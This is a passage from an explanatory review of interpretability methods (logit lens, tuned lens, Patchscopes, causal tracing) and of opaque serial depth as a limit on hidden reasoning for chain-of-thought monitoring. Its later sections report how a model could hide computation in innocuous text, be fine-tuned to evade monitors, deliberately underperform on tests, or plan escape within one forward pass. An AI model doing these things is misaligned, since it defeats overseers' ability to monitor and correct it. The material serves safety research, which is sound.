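The logit lens can miss an answer that an earlier layer stores in a different direction from the matching output vector. Gupta and colleagues found signs of this in early layers, where the logit lens mostly ranked tokens outside the 1,000 most common first and gave common words much less probability than the final output did. They chose the tuned lens because they consider it more faithful in these layers. They support this by reporting that its average probability for each token matched that of the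 final output. But the tuned lens is trained to imitate that output, so we would expect the averages to match. Even a lens that ignored the hidden state would pass this test if it always gave each token its average probability.

Curth and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it compensates for later layers, and they wanted to know how close a hidden state already was to one that gives the answer. In the invented example from the first section, the hidden state after the middle layer is (2, 0), and a later layer adds (0, 2). If the later layer did this for every prompt, a tuned lens could learn to add (0, 2) itself. It would then rank "Slow" first at the middle layer, by 3.2 to 2, instead of the intermediate answer "slow". The effect should be weaker in real tuned lenses, because they learn from ordinary text, where most words need no capital, but the training still favours final answers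 over intermediate ones.

The tuned lens is therefore better for measuring how early the model's final output becomes predictable. A clear result from the logit lens is more convincing evidence of an intermediate answer, because the logit lens isn't trained to predict the final output.

A model may not output the right answer even when it can be read from intermediate layers. In the model Phi-4-Reasoning, Curth and colleagues could read the right relation from intermediate layers in up to half of the ten-hop family stories, but only about 10 per cent were still right at the final layer. The model often produced a blank to be filled in instead. The researchers suspect this happened partly because the prompts weren't in the format the model was trained on.

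Some readable components even work against the correct answer. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They selected neurons and other small components whose output vectors favour or suppress words for truth and falsity. Each model's verdict depended on only one or two of these components. Some of the others had no effect, and some pushed the model away from the correct answer. A researcher who looked only at the vocabulary would have concluded that all of them helped the model judge truth.

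### Letting the model do the decoding

Patchscopes avoids some of the limits of a lens by having the model's own layers decode a hidden state. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Patchscopes* and used it to trace how Vicuna 13B assembles the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". Hidden states from the end of the name produced a description of Wales when taken from the first two layers, of the title when taken from layers 4 and 5, and of Diana herself when taken from layer 6.

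The Patchscopes paper also tests how well its method recovers a model's final prediction from earlier layers, by inserting the hidden state into a prompt that only repeats tokens. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, Patchscopes did better than the logit lens and a form of tuned lens from layer 10 upward. All the methods did badly below that. The tuned lens in this test was a regression that predicts the last hidden state, while Belrose and colleagues train the original to match the model's final probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show that Patchscopes beats the original.

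In another test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with probes on 12 kinds of fact in GPT-J. To find a country's largest city, for example, they took the hidden state for "States" from a text about the United States and put it in place of the x in "The largest city in x". Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six kinds of fact and less accurate on one. It found a country's currency in 51 per cent of cases, against 18 per cent for the probe. The test somewhat favoured Patchscopes, because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, very few for training a probe, and because Patchscopes could try inserting the state at every layer.

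The main weakness of Patchscopes is that the layers above the insertion can add information. If the model writes "New York City", the inserted state may have encoded the city, or it may have encoded only the United States, and later layers recalled the city from that. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and guarantee only that no further information comes from the original prompt.

This matters for two-hop questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A hidden state that represents only the song could lead the second run to write "John Lennon", even if the original run never identified him. The Patchscopes evidence that the model identifies Lennon as a first step, at the word "Imagine", is therefore weaker than it looks, although Biran and colleagues' experiments with blocked attention independently support that step. Researchers can reduce the problem by inserting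 the state at a high layer, which leaves the model fewer layers to recall anything new.

### When other layers make up for a missing one

Suppose layer A adds 3 to the answer's score, and layer B adds 2.5 only when A is missing. Deleting A lowers the score from 3 to 2.5, a drop of only a sixth of what A contributes. Deleting B alone doesn't change the score. A researcher who deleted one layer at a time would conclude that neither matters much, but deleting both would lower the score by the full 3.

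Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". In each run, they replaced the output of one attention or feedforward block with its output on a different prompt. They compared how far the score of the model's top token fell with how much the block normally added to that score.

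The two measures disagreed in most layers. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention block of layer 20 contribute much more. When attention outputs in the middle layers were replaced, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, can't explain this, because the model was trained without it.

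McGrath and colleagues found a second cause. Some late feedforward blocks normally lower the score of the top token, and they lower it less when an earlier block stops raising it. In a variant of the invented example, layer B always subtracts five sixths of what A adds. A adds 3 and B subtracts 2.5, so the normal score is 0.5. As before, deleting A lowers the score by 0.5, but deleting B now raises it by 2.5 instead of leaving it unchanged. Intervening on B as well as A therefore distinguishes the two mechanisms.

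Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search for self-repair to single attention heads and ordinary text. They found it in many later layers across several model families. On average it made up for only part of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

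Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of the self-repair they measured to a rescaling step outside the attention and feedforward blocks. Just before the output matrix, the model divides the hidden state by a number proportional to its length. Deleting a component usually shortens the hidden state, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions grow. Suppose the right token has a score of 10, of which the deleted head supplied 0.5, and rescaling increases the rest by 2 per cent. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

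They also found that setting a head's output to zero changed the rescaling more reliably than replacing it with the head's output on another text. Zeroing one head in Pythia-160M could even raise the score of the right token when the head had been supporting that token.

Zeroing can also take a component outside its natural range. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for a true statement and 1 for a false one with otherwise identical wording. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, 5 is a dose of +1, the midpoint of 3 is a dose of 0, and 1 is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero is therefore a dose of −1.5, which pushes it past the value for a false statement when the researcher meant to remove its information about truth.

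Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to propose a single explanation for self-repair. They changed the one or two neurons that carry the verdict in each model by different doses, and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict:

contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the changed neurons, and γ (gamma) is a fixed number for each component. If own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 in the undisturbed model, 0.5 at a dose of 0, and 2 at a dose of −1. The component follows the same rule at every dose, even though it seems to compensate when the earlier neurons fail. It already offsets their effect in the undisturbed model, and the intervention only takes away the effect it was offsetting.

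They fitted these lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the results at ½ and −½, with a typical error of 9 per cent of a component's range. Of the 81 components that the changed neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the effect in the cases they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

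This is good evidence against a repair mechanism that switches on only after damage, at least for these components, but it is not a general explanation. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, the new doses lay between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might also have predicted the results. The straight line also failed at doses well below −1. The team chose the components for their truth-related vocabulary and tested one kind of question, plus a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small. They have not shown that fixed counterweights account for the variation that Rushing and Nanda found in ordinary text.

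When a model keeps most of its accuracy after losing a middle layer, that layer may have contributed little on the text tested, or other layers may have compensated for its absence. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the layer did little in the intact model.

### Does finding a fact show where to change it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no connection between the layer where a model seems to store a fact and the best layer to edit to change that fact. The experiments used GPT-J, which is now an old model.

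Causal tracing is a form of activation patching used to locate facts in a model. A researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores the original states at a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability of the right answer recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carry. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one feedforward block, to replace each fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They tried ROME at nine layers.

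At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, edits were slightly less successful where tracing found more of the fact (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7 per cent may reflect the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the result also held for other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to a paraphrase, and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across four editing methods and five kinds of task, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

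Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information that the model stores elsewhere. For example, if layer 15 adds 3 to the score of "Spain", an edit at layer 6 that adds 5 to the score of "Sweden" changes the answer without changing the stored fact. On this view, the layers where an edit can change the model's answer need not be the layers where tracing shows that the model carries the fact.

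Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, drew a stronger conclusion from a study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. They began with an existing method that uses probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a fixed vector to each head's output. This made the answers more truthful and worked far better than the same treatment of 16 random heads, which looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

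But the method takes its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads, so it may find poor vectors for the heads it doesn't choose. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random heads then did about as well as the chosen ones, and both did nearly as well as training the whole model. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective on their own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

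This result shows that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a behaviour is located unless equally well-designed edits fail elsewhere. It doesn't show that truthfulness is spread evenly over the model, because an optimised edit can add behaviour that a head never produced before.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) gives a more favourable picture of some kinds of localisation. It distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that extract it for the answer. It argues that output-based tracing methods mostly find the extraction components, and that edits to these are less robust than edits to the lookup components. If this is right, the location of an edit matters little for changing one answer but more for making the change last.

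The link between tracing and editing also varies from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked in layers where tracing found little. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so a fault in tracing is unlikely to explain the difference. The paper chose where to edit by testing edits in the layers directly.

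Tracing can place the same fact at different layers of the same model. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Some editing methods still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose six neighbouring layers in each model, which makes the method less dependent on any one layer, but tracing can still pick the wrong ones.

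Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so all these methods are hard to check. If researchers use one method to define the right location and another to find it, they learn only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this circularity by fixing which weights will store certain information before the model learns it, so researchers can test a method against a known location. A method that passes could still fail on an ordinary model, which may store facts differently.

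### Is a layer the right unit?

A layer contains thousands of components that can do unrelated things. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues traced 53 per cent of the effect on the true-or-false verdict to a single neuron in layer 18. The layer has more than 11,000 neurons, so attributing the verdict to the whole layer would be misleading.

A single job can also involve several layers. In Gemma-2-9B-it, the verdict depended on one neuron in layer 28 and another in layer 33. In models with such a pair, Ahmad and colleagues found that making small changes to both neurons at once affected later components more than the sum of the effects of changing each alone. If only one neuron changes, the other still carries part of the signal, so testing one layer at a time would underestimate each neuron's effect.

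Some methods therefore look for features, each roughly one concept, without tying them to a single layer. They build on the transcoder, which ordinarily replaces one layer's feedforward block. A transcoder learns to produce the same output as the block from the same input, but it uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This makes it easier to see which concepts led to an output.

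A cross-layer transcoder describes how features produce later outputs. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic used this design to trace how a model got from Dallas to Texas to Austin. A crosscoder trained across layers describes what persists from one layer to the next. It takes in hidden states from several layers and reconstructs them all from one shared set of features. If "Texas" stays in the residual stream from layer 8 to layer 20, a separate set of features for each layer might list it 13 times in total, while a crosscoder can list it once.

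Both make an explanation shorter, but they can hide the order of the steps. Suppose layer 9 produces a signal and layer 10 transforms it. A cross-layer transcoder could learn one feature that takes its input at layer 9 and supplies the outputs of both layers. The resulting map would show one step where the model took two. To learn whether layers carry out subtasks in order, researchers would have to check such a map against the model itself.

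Different sets of features can also explain the same hidden state. The hidden state (2, 2) is the sum of 2 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0, 1), which suggests two active features. It is also 2 × (1, 1), which suggests one. A method designed to use fewer active features will produce the second description, but this doesn't show that the model uses (1, 1) as a single feature.

The same choice arises in real models. Ahmad and colleagues broke down each block's output in two ways, by its individual neurons and by a set of directions calculated from its weights. The neurons and the directions each add up to the same output, and some of each followed the paper's straight-line rule. So an explanation that predicts the effects of interventions may not be the only one that does.

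Transcoders are also limited because each one is trained to imitate a single version of a model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used transcoders to study how edited facts change the inner workings of Gemma-2-2B. It kept the transcoder fixed while editing the model, and the transcoder became much less accurate as the number of edits grew, so it edited only one fact in each copy of the model. An explanation of one version of a model may also need to be rechecked after further training.

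### What a claim about a layer should predict

A good claim about a layer lets researchers predict the results of interventions. For example, if layer 14 produces "slow" and layer 20 capitalises it, the model should answer "Cold" when researchers replace "slow" with "cold" between those layers. If they replace it only partly, the scores should shift partly towards "Cold". In both cases, the altered state should stay within the range of states that the model produces on real prompts.

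Predictions can also test a reading method. The tuned lens passed Gupta and colleagues' other checks, and only its failed prediction for Llama 3 8B gave them reason to doubt its results for that model.

The claim should also hold for inputs that weren't used to find the layer. If layer 14 finds opposites, it should do so for new words, for differently worded prompts, and when the next subtask is translation instead of capitalising. A result that disappears when the wording changes, as the location found for the Eiffel Tower fact did, may reflect the prompt more than the layer.

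Researchers have to run the same test at other layers, with equal effort to make the intervention work there. Before layer 14, there should be no "slow" to replace. From layer 14 to layer 19, the replacement should produce "Cold", because the residual stream carries the word upward. After layer 20, the replacement should come too late to change the answer. A researcher who tried only layer 16 would see the answer change, but couldn't tell from this which layer had produced "slow" or which one capitalised it.

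## How much reasoning can a model do between visible tokens?

The number of layers in a model limits how much reasoning it can do before it writes the next token, so the layers are of some use to an overseer who doesn't know what any of them does. Researchers have calculated such limits for real models in elementary operations, such as additions, but nobody knows how many of these make up a step of reasoning.

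### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. AI companies already use it to check that their agents don't take unauthorised actions, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). But monitoring can't catch reasoning that the model never writes down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore concludes that anyone who uses monitoring to argue that a system is safe must also show that the system can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone.

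*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a task needs a long enough series of dependent steps, a model has to write some of its reasoning as text, which people can read. This is because a higher layer's result can reach a lower layer only as a written token.

In a 60-layer model, a chain of hidden computation passes through at most 60 layers, whether it stays at one word or spans 50 words. Attention can't extend this limit, because every transfer to a later word also moves the computation up a layer.

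The argument works only if the task needs a long series of steps. A model can sometimes do in parallel what a person would do in order, as with the chain of eight family relations, which takes seven steps in sequence but only three if the relations are combined in pairs. Complexity theorists have shown that some problems, including a general form of planning, have no such shortcut if certain widely believed conjectures hold. But those results describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so we can't use them to determine whether a particular plan, such as copying a file to an outside server, is too long for a particular model.

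The text also has to mean the same thing to the model as it does to the reader. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) acknowledge that a transformer could in theory hide computation in ordinary-looking text so that no monitor could detect it. They cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought to do well struggled to evade a monitor, but expect that fine-tuning a model to evade one would eventually work.

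Even when both conditions hold, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the visible tokens. Google's Gemma 3 models choose each token from a vocabulary of 262,144, or 2^18, so one token carries at most 18 bits, far less than a hidden state can. A model could write down a file name it needs for its next step and leave out why it chose that file.

### Counting elementary operations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the limit by circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory. Counting layers would be simpler, but designs differ in what they call a layer. A circuit breaks a computation into gates that each do one simple operation. In their version, a gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so gates that run in parallel don't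 add to it.

Different circuits can compute the same function f, and the shallowest one sets its depth:

depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the circuit's longest path

Only circuits of reasonable size count, meaning at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Otherwise, a huge table listing the answer to every possible input would qualify as a shallow circuit.

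Researchers calculate opaque serial depth by marking the points in a computation that people can interpret, such as written tokens, and finding the greatest depth between one marked point and the next. A model that writes 1,000 tokens can do a very long computation overall, but its opaque serial depth is still that of a single forward pass.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is usually infeasible, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output.

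- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a non-linear function. This takes 2 operations in sequence.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the results (2) and applies the function (1), which makes 4. Adding a, b, c and d takes only two steps because the network can compute a + b and c + d at the same time.
- The output neuron multiplies its four inputs (1) and adds the results (2), which makes 3.

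The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

The same method works for Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only a window of 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four can attend to the whole text of T tokens and have a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T. Reading in a token and scoring the next one add 48. The bound is therefore

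22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15 and the bound is 4,490. For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, the bound is 11,662.

The bound depends far more on the number of layers than on anything else. By these formulas, doubling the number of layers adds 4,442 to the bound for the 1B model, while doubling the width of its hidden states and feedforward blocks adds 210 and doubling the length of the text adds 8.

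A bound of 4,490 doesn't mean the model can take 4,490 steps of reasoning. In each layer with a depth of 169, additions in long sums account for 124 of the operations. If turning "slow" into "Slow" took one such layer, this step would use all 169. The true depth could also be much lower than the bound, because a better circuit may exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released an automatic calculator that gives 5,728 for the same model, 28 per cent more than their calculation by hand, because it misses some ways to merge operations.

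This makes models difficult to compare. The calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feedforward components for each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Much of the difference comes from the number of layers, 28 in the first model and 48 in the second, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues take it as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are shallower. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) later used the calculator on Gemma 4 and reported the opposite order. The bound was 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token, and 13,750 for the ordinary 31-billion-parameter version.

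### Which text counts as a readable step?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which points are interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a fixed rule. They wrote the paper at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under their rule, a model's written tokens count as a readable step if they meet these conditions:

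- The model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as text.
- Its developers haven't added outputs without such a meaning, for example new tokens that stand for nothing in human language.
- Its developers haven't changed it to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example as a code for its hidden states.

They add that training must not adjust the tokens as if they were continuous numbers inside the network.

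The depth measure doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the chain of thought. If a company rewards a model only for correct answers and its chain of thought gradually turns into gibberish, its depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues left legibility out so that a company can work out the depth from the design and training plan before it trains the model. They also worry that a legibility requirement would encourage companies to train models to write clean English, which might make the text a less accurate record of the reasoning. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but a monitor may not be able to understand them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing this by paraphrasing the chain of thought. If the model does worse with the paraphrase, it may have relied on something that human readers don't see.

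Sheffield and colleagues also allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which reduces the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this comes to 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. The part in brackets varies little between models, so depth closely follows the number of layers in most open models.

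DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an exception. It repeats a normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to its depth. Each run handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so the procedure can't contribute to hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi K3, whose extra depth comes from a form of attention that passes information from token to token.

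In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers split it between model size and data as they have in the past, depth will grow by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

Commercial developers mostly keep their designs secret. In September 2026, Fortune covered reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs a token through some of the same layers several times. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as responding that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

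If so, Astra doesn't carry out thousands of hidden passes for each token. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the statement into a number. Sheffield and colleagues add that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is much harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though the cause is unclear. In *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research asks companies to publish which designs they think would make models harder to monitor, and proposes opaque serial depth as the baseline measure.

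### What models solve without writing anything

The depth bound limits how much reasoning a model can do between tokens, and tests without written reasoning show some of what models can do within that limit. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports tests of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B after they were taught invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

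Newer models do better. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*, from January 2026, reports results on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-hop and 34 per cent of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31 and 7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

Other tests estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* (December 2025) estimated it using easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. The human times were estimated by Claude Opus 4.5 rather than measured.

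*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers used 37 benchmarks, but Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of them, so there weren't enough hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. Using the 31 benchmarks with one-token answers, they first estimated 150 minutes. They then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of those tasks, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

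A commenter objected that nothing in the data supported this assumption, and that Astra might well solve half of a new set of tasks lasting two to four hours. Using three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten gave an estimate of 39 minutes and raised the upper end of its range to almost five hours. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* also cites a figure of 30 minutes from the UK AI Security Institute, for mathematics alone. A horizon of at least several minutes seems well supported, but the upper limit is a guess.

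Human time is also a poor measure of serial steps, because a model may recall in one step what a person would spend half an hour looking up. Chains of lookups are a better measure. Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a benchmark with chains of up to ten lookups. This doesn't prove that it took ten serial steps, since it could in principle combine neighbouring lookups in pairs and finish in four rounds. Astra did much worse on some puzzles, solving 31 per cent of the sudokus and 15 per cent of the KenKen puzzles, which combine arithmetic with a number grid.

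Factors other than depth also limit hidden reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points, from 77 per cent. The filler contains no information about the problem. It barely changes the opaque serial depth, because it creates no path from the higher layers back to the lower ones, but it gives the model at least 500 more positions at which to compute in parallel. The longer prompt might also have changed how the model approached the task, and filler lowered its score on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers.

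Test scores may understate what a model can do. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may not try as hard when it has to answer immediately, or may deliberately underperform. Researchers could fine-tune the model on the task, but that might teach it an ability it didn't have.

Commenters on the Astra estimate disagreed about what it means for monitoring. One argued that a person could consider in a few minutes whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions might help. Another thought 15 to 60 minutes of hidden reasoning wouldn't be enough to evade good monitors or make long-term plans. Both could be right, because a model might need only a few steps to conclude that it is being tested, and no realistic depth bound rules that out. The bound is more useful against plans that require a long series of choices.

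### Do models work out the answer before they write?

A model could also work out its answer while reading the question, then write an explanation that doesn't affect the answer. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and token position to predict the value of each variable. No sum appeared in both the training and the test problems, so the probes couldn't just memorise results.

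Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the best probes found the value of A in only 18 to 26 per cent of cases before the written chain began. They found the value of B, which takes just one addition, in 29 to 67 per cent. During the chain, accuracy for both variables rose above 93 per cent in every model, usually a few tokens before the model wrote the value.

The early results for B suggest that models do some of the work while reading the question, whether or not they need the result. In one version of the task, Kudo and colleagues added a variable C that was irrelevant to the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the probes did about as well for C (44 per cent) as for B (48 per cent) before the chain. Once the model began to write, the probes could fully read B but not C.

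The researchers then replaced hidden states with ones from another problem. This changed the final answer when they did it within the written chain, but not in the question. Each written step depended on the one before, and the answer depended mostly on the last part of the chain. This is good evidence that, in this task, the models use what they write.

But the prompts contained examples with every step written out, and the models followed that format, so the study doesn't show whether they could have solved the problems without writing out the steps. A newer model may not need to do so for such small sums. Astra scored 100 per cent on a different arithmetic benchmark without any written reasoning. Written reasoning is most useful to a monitor on problems that are too long for one forward pass, and there may be fewer of these with each new generation of models.

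### Looped, latent-reasoning and diffusion models

The structural argument applies to standard transformers. Other designs let a model pass results back to its lower layers without writing them as text, and the opaque serial depth of these designs can be much greater. The table compares their depth with that of one forward pass of a similar standard model.

| Design | What returns to the lower layers | Opaque serial depth |
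|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens only | 1 pass |
| Looped transformer, k loops | Hidden states, within one token | About k passes |
| Latent reasoning, n steps | Hidden states, in place of written tokens | About n passes |
| Diffusion, T rounds, readable drafts | Drafts of the text | About 1 pass |
| Diffusion, T rounds, unreadable drafts | Drafts and accompanying vectors | About T passes |
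| Unreadable long-term memory | Stored hidden states | No fixed limit |

Astra reportedly uses a recurrent-depth design called a looped transformer. Looping doesn't always make a model unusually deep. Sheffield and colleagues note that 60 layers used twice are about as deep as 120 ordinary ones. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that reusing layers doesn't alone suppress written reasoning, and that making an ordinary model larger can also reduce how much it needs to write. But a developer can increase the number of loops much more easily than the number of layers.

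A variant that saves memory by storing fewer results is riskier. A model with ten loops might keep results for only five, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* explains that the next token can then attend to the previous token's loop 6 result during its own loop 1, build on it in later loops, and pass a still deeper result to the token after that. The hidden chain then grows with the length of the text, even though each token gets only ten loops.

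Extra loops may add less reasoning than the bound suggests. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on school mathematics problems for up to 128 loops. In three of them, the hidden state after each layer soon stopped changing from one loop to the next. The loops also tended to repeat the same stages of processing, much like repeated runs of an ordinary forward pass. A depth bound counts every loop equally, even one that changes almost nothing. Some commenters on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent* think that looped models might be easier to interpret, because their hidden states have to stay close to a form that the model can turn into words. There is little evidence for this, and none from a model of Astra's size.

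COCONUT, a latent reasoning design, uses the model's final hidden state directly as the next input, without choosing a token. A thousand such steps make the opaque serial depth a thousand times that of one pass. Some models write text alongside these hidden steps, but this doesn't reduce the depth, because the model can still reason along the hidden path.

The calculated depth of a diffusion model depends heavily on whether its intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block for up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current draft and, for each position, a vector that blends the tokens to which it assigns high probability. If these intermediate states count as unreadable, Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. The model usually stops after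 12 to 16 rounds, so the depth in practice is about a third of this. If the intermediate states count as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

To find out which figure is more realistic, Engels and colleagues limited each vector to a blend of the eight most likely tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it doesn't seem to need the information they removed. When they selected tokens more strictly, most of those that remained were guesses at the final text or at words close to it in meaning. Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as a deep model, because it never learned these vectors from human writing. They doubt that interpretability methods can fully replace a written chain of thought, especially in larger models.

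Even readable drafts may not explain much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a draft that contains "The answer is 8", followed by one with "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the answer changed, but not why. DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on existing tests of monitorability, but Engels and colleagues warn that this result depends on details of its design and training, and may not hold for later models.

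### Turning depth into steps

A depth bound counts all operations equally, whether they rescale a vector or help choose the next move in a plan. Dividing the computation by layer could show what the operations achieve. For example, if researchers found that each reasoning step that depends on the previous one takes about five layers, they could estimate that a 60-layer model can do up to 12 such steps in one pass. That estimate would be more useful to an overseer than a depth bound of 10,000 operations.

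The usable depth may be even lower. A model can identify John Lennon in such a late layer that too few layers remain to look up his wife, and in several models the upper half of the layers seems mostly to refine the current prediction. A depth bound doesn't account for either effect. But researchers have found ordered steps only in some tasks, so they can't yet replace the bound with a reliable count of steps.

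If an overseer could read everything that passes through layer 30 of a 60-layer model, that layer would count as an interpretable point and the opaque serial depth would fall by about half. Finding the word "slow" there with a logit lens isn't enough, because the rest of the hidden state continues to layer 31 unread. As Engels and colleagues did with DiffusionGemma, researchers would have to remove everything except the readable part and check that the model still works just as well.

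## Can monitors read intermediate steps from the middle layers?

Researchers can read some intermediate answers from the middle layers of current commercial models, and have shown in several tests that later layers use these answers. An overseer can therefore look for steps that a model never writes down. But a model can use information that researchers can't read, and it can behave well even when its middle layers contain alarming words.

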